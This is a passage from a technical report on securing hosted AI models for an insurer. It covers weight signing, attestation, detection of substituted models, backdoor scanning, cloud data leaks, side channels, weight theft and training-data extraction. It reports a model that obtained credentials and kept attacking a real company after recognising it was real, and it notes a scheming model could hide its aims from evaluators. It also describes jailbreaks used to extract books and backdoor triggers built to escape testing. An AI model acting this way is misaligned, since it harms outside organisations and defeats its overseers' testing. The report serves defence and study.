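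Restarting the serving machine replaces altered weights with a fresh copy from storage. This is a simple repair if the attacker no longer has access and has not changed the stored file, but it also destroys the evidence. An insurer that restarts its assistant after a strange answer may never learn whether someone changed the model, so it should first save the weights from memory if it controls the machine. Encrypted memory and attestation (signed evidence from hardware about what a machine is running) can make some changes to a running model harder to carry out or hide.

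## Checking that a hosted model is the right one and is sound

An insurer that depends on a hosted model has to check whether the stored file is the one it approved, whether the serving machine is running that file, and whether the approved model is free of hidden behaviour. Each check needs its own evidence. A file can match its fingerprint while the machine runs an altered copy in memory. Even if the machine runs the approved model, that model may contain a backdoor that its maker never found.

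### Signing the stored file

A model's fingerprint, or hash, is typically 32 or 64 bytes long, however large the file. If the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. But a fingerprint does not show who computed it. If an intruder can replace both the model and the fingerprint stored beside it, the replacement will pass the check, so the insurer also needs a signature.

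*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) adapts Sigstore, an open framework for signing software, to AI models. For the insurer, signing would work roughly as follows.

1. The person who approves the model runs a program that hashes its files. These should include the tokenizer, the chat template and any adapter as well as the weights.
2. Sigstore confirms the signer's identity through an account they already have, such as a company login, and links that identity to a signing key.
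3. The program puts the fingerprints into a short statement and signs it. Sigstore records the signature in a log, where the insurer can notice if someone else signs a model in its name.
4. Before loading the model, the serving software hashes the files again, checks the signature and confirms that the expected person made it. If anything differs, it refuses to load the model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, object that most signing schemes assume a single trusted signer and require a complete new signature after any change. The insurer's model has at least two contributors, the maker of the base model and the insurer. The insurer could check the maker's signature on the download and then sign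 the finished folder, including the adapter, but it has to keep both records to know later whose part went wrong.

Many models come without a signature to check. Gan and Ghodsi attribute known supply chain attacks to the lack of such checks in existing AI systems. A model's page on Hugging Face may list a fingerprint for each file if the uploader supplied one, but a downloader has no sure way to verify the page's contents. Gan and Ghodsi also cite a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's internal models. Signing would help in such a case only if the intern had no right to sign. Otherwise, the signature would show whose key was used to sign the sabotaged model.

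Signatures also depend on attackers being unable to solve certain mathematical problems. Gan and Ghodsi sign models with ECDSA, a common algorithm that a large enough quantum computer could break. In August 2024, NIST published two standards for signatures designed to resist attacks by such computers.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommended quantum-resistant signatures for AI training data in May 2025. The same advice makes sense for models. An insurer that switches to these signatures should also re-sign any older models still in use, because anyone able to forge the old signatures could sign a tampered file as the insurer. A fingerprint of the original model in the insurer's own protected records would still reveal the tampering, as long as the hash function remains secure.

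### Proving what a machine is running

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot read or change. NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors. Intel's version for CPUs, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine from the provider's control software and from other tenants.

Attestation lets a customer check that the protection is switched on. The chip maker gives each processor a secret key and publishes a certificate that others can use to verify signatures made with that key. When the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded and signs the result. The insurer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. If they match, that software can hash the weights as it loads them and reject a model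 whose hash is wrong. The insurer can also store the weights in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to a machine that has passed these checks.

Attestation protects a model only if every part it relies on is sound. If the approved serving software has a flaw that lets an intruder rewrite the weights, the attestation will be correct but the model will still be unsafe. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, add that the provider has to be willing to offer attestation, outsiders need to be able to inspect the serving software, and someone has to distribute the right fingerprints. They say attestation shifts trust from the provider to the hardware's manufacturer.

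Protection seems to slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100, with and without protection. Protection reduced the text produced per second by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with a single request. The first word of an answer took 9% to 16% longer to appear, a delay of at most 11 milliseconds, which a claims handler would not notice.

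Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they observed the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. They recovered keys used to sign attestations on Intel machines, and keys from software running inside the protected area on AMD machines. Someone with an Intel attestation key can produce a false attestation for an unprotected machine, including one with an NVIDIA graphics processor. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a remote intruder or another tenant could not carry it out. The provider's own staff could, and confidential computing is supposed to protect the insurer from them too.

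### Checking weights on the graphics processor

Software usually hashes a model on the main processor and then copies it to the graphics processor. Someone with access to the memory or the connection between them could change the weights after the check. Hashing on the main processor is also slow, which gives operators in a hurry to add machines a reason to skip the check. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters, and Spoczynski and Melara put the time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes.

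Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics processor after they arrive there. It splits them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single fingerprint is left. In its fastest form, this was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor, depending on the model and the hash function. At the largest speedup, the 26 seconds would fall to about a tenth of a second. Signing took another 9 milliseconds, and for GPT2-XL the method needed only 54 megabytes of memory beyond the model's 8.6 gigabytes.

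Sentry can also produce a fingerprint for each layer of a model. An insurer that had paid to have the last few layers fine-tuned could then confirm that the other layers had not changed.

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to detect tampering that occurs before the weights reach the graphics processor's memory, and they assumed that the machine running the check is secure. Sentry would miss a later Rowhammer attack unless the operator ran the check again. Each check takes a tenth of a second, so running it often is practical for small models. An intruder who controls the machine could falsify the result, so the check needs to run on protected hardware.

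Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, want to combine the two by putting the hashing and the model inside one protected area that covers both processors. They report that hashing on the graphics processor cuts the time for 100 gigabytes from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, since moving that much data takes about 3 seconds at the 32 gigabytes per second they give for the connection. But they list attestation and tamper-proof verification as dependent on a coming extension of TDX. Their example code also reads the model file once to hash it and then opens it again to load it, so the file could be changed in between, which the design is meant to prevent.

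### When a provider serves a different model

An insurer that buys access to a model through an interface usually receives only text. The provider might save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits. It might do this for every request or only some, perhaps when its machines are busy.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models on three of them. They identified each model with a fingerprinting test, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. This kind of fingerprint is a pattern in the answers, not a hash. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different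 model from the one advertised. For example, two services sold a model as OpenAI's GPT-5 that looked like GLM-4, a small open model.

Some of these failures could be errors in the test. On one service, the model sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and a seller would not save money by making that substitution. A model can also match the genuine one and still perform poorly. On two services, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model closely but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. An insurer using one of these services to read medical reports could have received unreliable results even though the model passed its identity check.

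The results show that customers can use the wrong model for a long time without noticing, since most of the research papers had passed peer review. These resellers were unofficial, and the results do not suggest that AWS or Google substitutes models.

Asking a model what it is does not help much. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, models could name their family and developer but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name. Comparing answers word for word with those from a trusted copy also fails, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. Even with all deliberate randomness switched off, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy in 100 queries.

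Statistical tests therefore compare many answers. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collect one answer to each prompt from the provider and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. They score each answer by how unlikely the trusted copy was to produce its words, then rank the provider's answer among the 100. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. If they bunch together, the provider is probably running something else. The test flags the provider when the genuine model would produce ranks at least that uneven less than 5% of the time.

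These tests can raise an alarm over a harmless difference. Zhu and colleagues also tried an older method called model equality testing, which compares two sets of answers character by character. It flagged one company's version of Mistral 7B in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the method flagged it in only 21% of trials.

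*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such differences from real substitution. Honest providers often choose their own settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and these tend to shift all the answers together. A substitute model used for one request in ten leaves most answers normal and makes a few of them strange. The test gives each answer a score:

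z = (surprise of the answer − surprise expected) ÷ standard deviation

Surprise here measures how improbable the answer's words are according to the trusted copy. The auditor first adjusts the scores for randomness so that the batch centres on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings normally produce. A test of 200 answers cost less than $0.16 in provider fees and took up to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

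*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) covers the case where a service switches models partway through a conversation. The table lists the published error rates. The tests were run on different models, so these rates can't be used to rank the tests.

| Test | Source | Substitution | Honest cases flagged | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | Zhang and colleagues | Another model for every answer | 3% | 95% |
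| Model equality testing | Zhang and colleagues | Another model for every answer | 5% | 81% |
| Ranking | Zhu and colleagues | 4-bit version, average over all shares of answers | 6% to 9% | 39% to 64% |
| Ranking | Zhu and colleagues | 8-bit version, average over all shares of answers | 6% to 9% | 5% to 13% |
| Counting strange answers | *API-TAIL* | Another model for one answer in ten | At most 7% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, none in one |
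| Conversation test | *Contagious Fingerprints* | Another model for one answer in four, over eight turns | 1% to 11% | About 35% |
| Conversation test | *Contagious Fingerprints* | Another model for half the answers, over eight turns | 1% to 11% | About 78% |

These tests can barely detect compression to 8 bits. The ranking test caught it about as often as it raised false alarms, except with one small Llama model. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to tell compressed models from the originals did no better than chance. This may mean that the compression does little harm, and the compressed models' exam scores were close to the originals'. Cai and colleagues treat undisclosed compression as substitution, whereas *API-TAIL* accepts 8-bit weights as honest. An insurer that cares about compression should have the number of bits written into its contract.

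A substitute model is harder to detect when it supplies only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from an 8-bit version of a large model, model equality testing flagged the mixture no more often than the genuine model. *API-TAIL* was built for such mixtures and usually did better, but it caught one substitute only 7% of the time, even when that substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. The substitute was an earlier version of the claimed Qwen model, hosted by the model's own developer. The same older model was much easier to catch when another company hosted it, so a detection rate measured with one host may not hold for another.

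When most providers are honest, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 services, 50 of which secretly use a different model for one answer in ten. With a detection rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, the auditor would flag about 35 of the dishonest services and 66 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong. Repeating the test would remove the false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a provider's unusual settings.

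A provider can also try to recognise audit requests and use the genuine model only for those. Well-known exam questions are easy to recognise, so Zhu and colleagues use ordinary conversations as prompts. They did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the weights, which nobody outside the company has for a closed model such as GPT-5. A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the official service, as Zhang and colleagues did, but someone who buys directly from the maker has nothing independent to compare with. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a service's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. The insurer can use this method to detect that a model has changed since approval, but not to check whether it was the right model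 then.

Verification is easier if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and customer agree in advance on the exact weights, compression, settings and random numbers. The customer, or an auditor with access to the weights, then recomputes some of the provider's answers and checks whether the results differ by more than rounding on different hardware would cause. A provider that will not offer attestation could still agree to this for an open model.

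### Searching an approved model for hidden behaviour

Comparing a hosted model with a trusted copy can expose a change that affects many answers. Zhu and colleagues detected hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits in 86% to 90% of trials, averaged over tests that varied the share of answers affected. They also detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 500 examples. A backdoor changes almost nothing until its trigger appears, so the same tests would probably miss it. If the trusted copy also contains the backdoor, the two models will agree even when the trigger is present.

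Testers can try to set off a backdoor with a large number of prompts. If it responds to a share p of the prompts they draw from, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, which makes p much smaller. Suppose one claim in 1,000 mentions a certain garage and one in 1,000 comes from a certain town. If the two are unrelated, one claim in a million has both triggers, and a test with 10,000 claims has a 99% chance of missing the backdoor.

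More tests do not help if none of them contains the trigger. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, the second trigger is a company's name, which the model's developer would have no reason to include in its tests. The insurer is more likely than the developer to find such a backdoor, because the insurer's claims contain its name and policy numbers. Neither would find a random string by guessing. Ten lowercase letters have about 141 trillion (26^10) combinations, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than four years.

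Scanners therefore look for traces that the backdoor leaves in the model, such as memorised poisoned examples or implanted neurons. Whether it leaves any depends on how the attacker made it. Searching for either kind of trace requires the model's weights, so a customer who can reach the model only through an interface must rely on the provider to run the search.

A scanner's detection rate is hard to interpret because researchers usually measure it on backdoors they planted themselves. An attacker with the same scanner can test a poisoned model before releasing it, and change the training until the model passes.

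Banerjee and Aarne consider methods for auditing models significantly underdeveloped, both those that only query a model and those that examine its weights. They propose that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. The organisers, but not the auditors, would know which models contained a backdoor, so the exercises could measure how many backdoors the auditors miss when someone is trying to fool them. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that a model capable of scheming could hide its aims from its evaluators, in which case good behaviour during a test would be weak evidence that the model is sound.

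They also recommend monitoring models in use, on the assumption that nobody may ever be certain a model is sound. Because an approved model might still misbehave, the insurer can compare each payment the assistant recommends with the policy's limits and have a handler approve the unusual ones. It can also keep the original letters, so that if a trigger is ever discovered, it can find out which claims contained it.

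## Leakage through the cloud infrastructure

An insurer that keeps old letters and the model's answers can investigate a faulty model later, but it also has more copies of its claimants' confidential information to protect. Someone who gains access to these copies, or to the stored weights, can read them without querying the model.

### Open storage and databases

Every storage bucket and database has settings that control who can access it. If an engineer carelessly makes one public, anyone who finds its address can copy the contents without a password.

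302.ai, which resells access to models from many companies, left a bucket on Microsoft's Azure cloud open in this way. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the site's researchers found 17.6 million files (22.7 terabytes) in it. Images, video and audio took up most of the space, but the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses that users had typed in. Because some businesses had built their own services on 302.ai, the bucket also contained conversations with their customers, including support chats from a sex doll manufacturer.

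The researchers found the bucket on August 2, 2026, wrote to the company on August 11 and saw on September 8 that it was closed. It stayed open for up to 37 days after they found it. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* points out that it is unknown how long the bucket had been open before that and whether anyone else copied the files. The article still credits the company with a prompt response, which seems generous because the bucket may have stayed open for up to four weeks after the researchers wrote.

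In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's internet-facing systems and within minutes found a database open to the public. It held more than a million log entries, going back to January 6, with secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could probably have changed or deleted records as well as read them. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

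Requiring a login does not protect data if anyone can create an account. The app Chat & Ask AI passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the app stored conversations in Google's Firebase service under settings that let strangers register as authenticated users and read those conversations. A researcher who goes by Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, some of whom had asked about suicide. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the developer, Codeway, fixed the error within hours of Harry's report on January 20, 2026, though the messages may already have been exposed for a long time.

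The companies that made the models were not at fault in this case, and an insurer that checked only their security would have missed the weak point. The insurer also needs to check the security of every company that stores its conversations, and to delete old conversations it no longer needs.

### Stolen credentials

DeepSeek's exposed logs contained keys, which could have led to further leaks. An intruder needs only a key with read access to copy training data or weights, whereas replacing a model in a registry requires write access.

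In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had left a test environment and broken into real organisations. According to The Record, a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet. GovTech reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live business data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.

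The leak was small, but none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them only when it reviewed its past tests after a similar incident at OpenAI. The insurer therefore needs alarms for both failed logins and unusual behaviour, such as a training account that suddenly reads the whole claims archive.

### Suppliers that handle prompts

Prompts often pass through more companies than the customer realises. A router such as OpenRouter forwards each request to one of many companies that host models, and some of those hosts resell another company's service.

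*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) traces what happens to prompts in transit. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained bait, such as a password, a web link or a key to an AWS account that the team controlled. Each secret went to only one provider in a single request, so anyone who used it must have got it from that request (UA.News, *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*).

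The bait exposed intruders at three or more hosting companies. In the most serious case, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours and later made tens of thousands of requests with them, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on models in Bedrock and created accounts so that they could return. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July and that none of the three companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

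One host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that the intruders were copying prompts at the entry point to the host's systems. Confidential computing on the graphics processor would not have prevented the copying if that entry point was outside the protected hardware.

Other leaks did not require a break-in. Several resellers could use ordinary logging tools to read and keep customers' prompts. Computers at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "zero data retention", an instruction not to store the prompt.

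Some links received visits months after the only request that contained them, and one appeared in a company's internal chat in China, so somebody had evidently kept the text. A visit alone does not prove that anyone stored a prompt, since a program might open links while checking it. Some American hosts resold the laboratory's models, so prompts from customers who had chosen an American company could also reach the laboratory.

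OpenRouter responded by dropping three hosts and removing 125 endpoints (the addresses through which it reaches models) from its zero-retention list. It said that nobody had broken into its own systems. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* advises customers to choose their hosts by name and remove keys from prompts before sending them. Removing keys would do little for the insurer, because a claimant's medical report would still be in the prompt. A direct contract with a large provider would protect the insurer better, since fewer companies would handle the report.

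### The intrusion at Anthropic

Suppliers of ordinary office software can also expose an AI company. In October 2026, the startup Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Its researchers had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral gained access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's chat system.

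Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached "a limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it found no sign that anyone else had used them.

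The two companies mainly disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum and that flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of its reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. If Cathedral did leave things out, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own records to know what stayed safe.

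Cathedral and Anthropic each had a reason to present the case as they did. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI security to the US government and that an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

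A breach at one supplier can also lead to a breach at another. Unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces this to a breach at Mercor, which handles data for AI companies, and the Mercor breach to one at the software company LiteLLM.

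### Reading a neighbour's memory

If the isolation between tenants on a shared machine fails, one tenant may be able to read another's data. Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach, their Rowhammer attack, to copy a language model's weights from a graphics card's memory. They also stole secret keys from an NVIDIA library of encryption algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, while the attacker's and victim's programs took turns running on the card.

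The researchers did this in their laboratory, so no customer's data leaked, and they had error correction turned off. They told NVIDIA on November 11, 2025, and then Google, AWS and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 reward. Prompts and answers also pass through the card's memory, so an attacker with this access should be able to read those too.

### What timing and size give away

Even if nobody can read the insurer's memory, others may learn something from how quickly its requests run or how much data they produce. Security specialists call these by-products side channels.

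A prompt cache shared between customers can leak information about their prompts through response times. An answer starts sooner when the prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, so an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the response. A fast answer suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for caches shared between users. They sent a prompt repeatedly from one account, then sent prompts with the same opening from another account and compared the delays with those for new random text. They counted a cache as shared only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. Seven services, including OpenAI's, met this standard. The test's accuracy depends on many requests, and an attacker learns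 much less from one reply because delays also depend on network traffic.

Providers can close this channel by giving each customer a separate cache. OpenAI now separates caches by organisation, though people within the same organisation can still share one. The attacker also has to guess the start of the prompt exactly. The claims assistant's prompts all begin with the insurer's standing instructions, so an outsider would need to know those before learning anything about a claimant.

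Someone who can watch the network but not decrypt it can use a different side channel. Many services stream their answers, sending a few characters at a time in encrypted packets. Encryption hides the words, but usually not their length:

packet size = length of the text + a fixed overhead

The sizes and timing of the packets form a pattern that depends partly on the subject of the conversation. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained programs to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering from these patterns alone. They tested 28 language models, and for many of them the programs scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct.

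Such a score can be misleading when the subject is rare, so a second estimate used a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to each one about money laundering. For many models, a program could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. At these rates, an internet provider watching 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them on the subject, would identify 50 to 200 of those 1,000 without wrongly flagging any others.

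OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to the pieces of a streamed answer, which disguises their size. Providers can also send several pieces together or add dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each method made the attack less accurate, but none gave complete protection. The insurer can also switch off streaming, so that an observer learns little more than the total length of the answer, but its claims handlers would then have to wait for the whole text.

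### Stealing the weights

A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines indefinitely and retrain it to remove its restrictions. Anthropic could shut out the unauthorised users of Claude Mythos because they depended on its machines, but it could not have done so if they had taken the weights. A thief can also copy a model by querying it, but that usually produces only an imitation.

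Weights can leak through a customer who has legitimate access to them. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mistral had given the customer access, so better protection of its own machines would not have prevented the leak.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels. Each level should stop attackers with roughly the resources shown in the table.

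| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
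| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, such as requiring two people to authorise access to weights. These controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND security levels according to what a model can do, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are the developers' own aims and recommendations, and do not prove that any company has reached a given level.

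Recent break-ins provide some indirect evidence. In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's systems through its public developer forum and reached its internal code in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI services. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. Infobae argues that these intrusions and Cathedral's failed to get past the strong protection around the models. But a recorder cannot copy weights, and an intruder who stops at code or salaries may never have tested that protection.

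Hacktron's costs also suggest that RAND's attack budgets need updating. Its three researchers reached a leading developer's code in a few days, spending well under the SL2 limit. AI agents let a small team do more with the same money, so security that was adequate against a $10,000 attack in 2024 may no longer be enough.

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and large models take time to copy. Anthropic's measures include limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold its weights. For one terabyte, or a million megabytes, the time is

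1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

At one megabyte per second, the time needed to copy the file rises to a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If the security team shut an intruder out after 12 hours, the intruder would have only 4% of the file. Ordinary answers would hardly be affected, because a 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes and the machine could still send more than 300 of them every second.

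The thief can shorten the wait by rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4, which reduces the terabyte to 250 gigabytes. At one megabyte per second, the transfer then takes about 2.9 days. With ten machines, each limited to that speed, it takes about 7 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to all the machines together, and it does not stop an insider who carries the weights out on a drive.

Limiting outbound transfer speed also protects small models less well. If the insurer's fine-tuned model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, an attacker can copy the 16-gigabyte file out in about four and a half hours even at one megabyte per second. An adapter file may take only minutes, so the insurer has to rely more on restricting who can read these files.

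## Leakage through the model's own answers

A model can reveal secrets in its answers even if access to its files is restricted. Someone allowed to ask it questions may be able to recover records from its training data, copy its abilities or obtain documents meant for another person. This can happen while every part of the system is working as its builders intended.

### Which records a model memorises

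A model has memorised a text when its weights encode that particular text, not just the patterns it shares with other texts. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), models memorise parts of their training data, but far from all of it.

Repeated records are at risk of leaking because each repetition strengthens their effect on the weights. If the insurer trains the model for three passes over 20,000 old claims, the model processes each claim three times. If every claim contains the same sentence once, the model processes that sentence 60,000 times.

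Unusual records are also at risk, because a model cannot learn to predict them from other records. It can predict most of an ordinary repair claim from thousands of similar ones, but it can reduce its training error on details like a policy number or a rare combination of illnesses only by memorizing them. Records that are both unusual and repeated are most at risk, such as a medical report that a claimant attached to every email in a long dispute.

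Attackers can exploit what a model has learned in three main ways, which require different knowledge.

| Attack | Meaning | What the attacker must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Training data extraction | Making a model reproduce specific training data word for word, or nearly so | Usually the opening words of the text; otherwise a way to tell real records from invented ones |
| Membership inference | Deciding whether a given record was in the training data | The record itself; for the strongest tests, also similar data, the means to train comparison models, and the model's word probabilities |
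| Model extraction | Copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it | For parameters, detailed probabilities from the interface; for abilities, many useful prompts and the means to train a model |

### Recovering whole books

The usual extraction test prompts a model with 50 tokens from a known training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. This works poorly on commercial chatbots, which tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it. Exact copying also becomes less likely as the text gets longer. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, its chance of reproducing 50 in a row is 0.99^50, or about 61%. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%.

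Ahmed and colleagues therefore looked for long, nearly exact passages. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply contained an unbroken stretch covering at least 60% of the words they were looking for, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book's text, until the model refused or reached the end, or until they had made a fixed number of requests.

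They then measured

share extracted = words in long matching passages ÷ words in the book

A passage counted only if it contained at least 100 matching words, with small gaps allowed. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book. The researchers had to jailbreak two of the models by sending random variations of the request until one worked.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
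|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted an identical request later, so it may have memorised more than that chapter. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of them could continue it.

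Most of the other attempts recovered less than 10% of a book. The researchers also mainly chose books that, according to an earlier study, an open model had highly memorised, and famous novels probably appear many times in web data. The results therefore do not show that anyone could extract a letter that appeared only once in a large model's training data.

A fine-tuned model may be more exposed, because its training data is small and each record may be repeated several times in training. Many of the insurer's documents also begin with a standard form, so an attacker who knows a claimant's name could guess the opening. The attacker would then have to work out whether the model's answer was real. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new scenes with the book's characters and plot but reproduced no passage long enough to count as extraction. A model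 could likewise invent a plausible medical history for a claimant.

The makers of the four models learned of these results in September 2025. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, but in December the method still worked on some of the systems. The insurer can defend its own model more simply by removing duplicate documents and unneeded personal details before training.

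### Testing whether a record was used

Membership inference lets an attacker who already has a record infer whether the model was trained on it. If the insurer trained a model only on claims it suspected of fraud, learning that a claimant's letter was in the training data would be damaging because it would reveal that suspicion.

The strongest tests compare the target with models the attacker has trained. The attacker builds many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and notes how well each predicts the record's words. The attacker then calculates

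likelihood ratio = probability of the target's score if it saw the record ÷ probability if it did not

A high ratio suggests that the target model trained on the record. The test takes a lot of computing, so most researchers had either used weaker tests or studied small models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied a strong test called LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

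The test worked, but not well, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes and colleagues describe the weaker tests, which need no reference models, as brittle and say their success is close to arbitrary.

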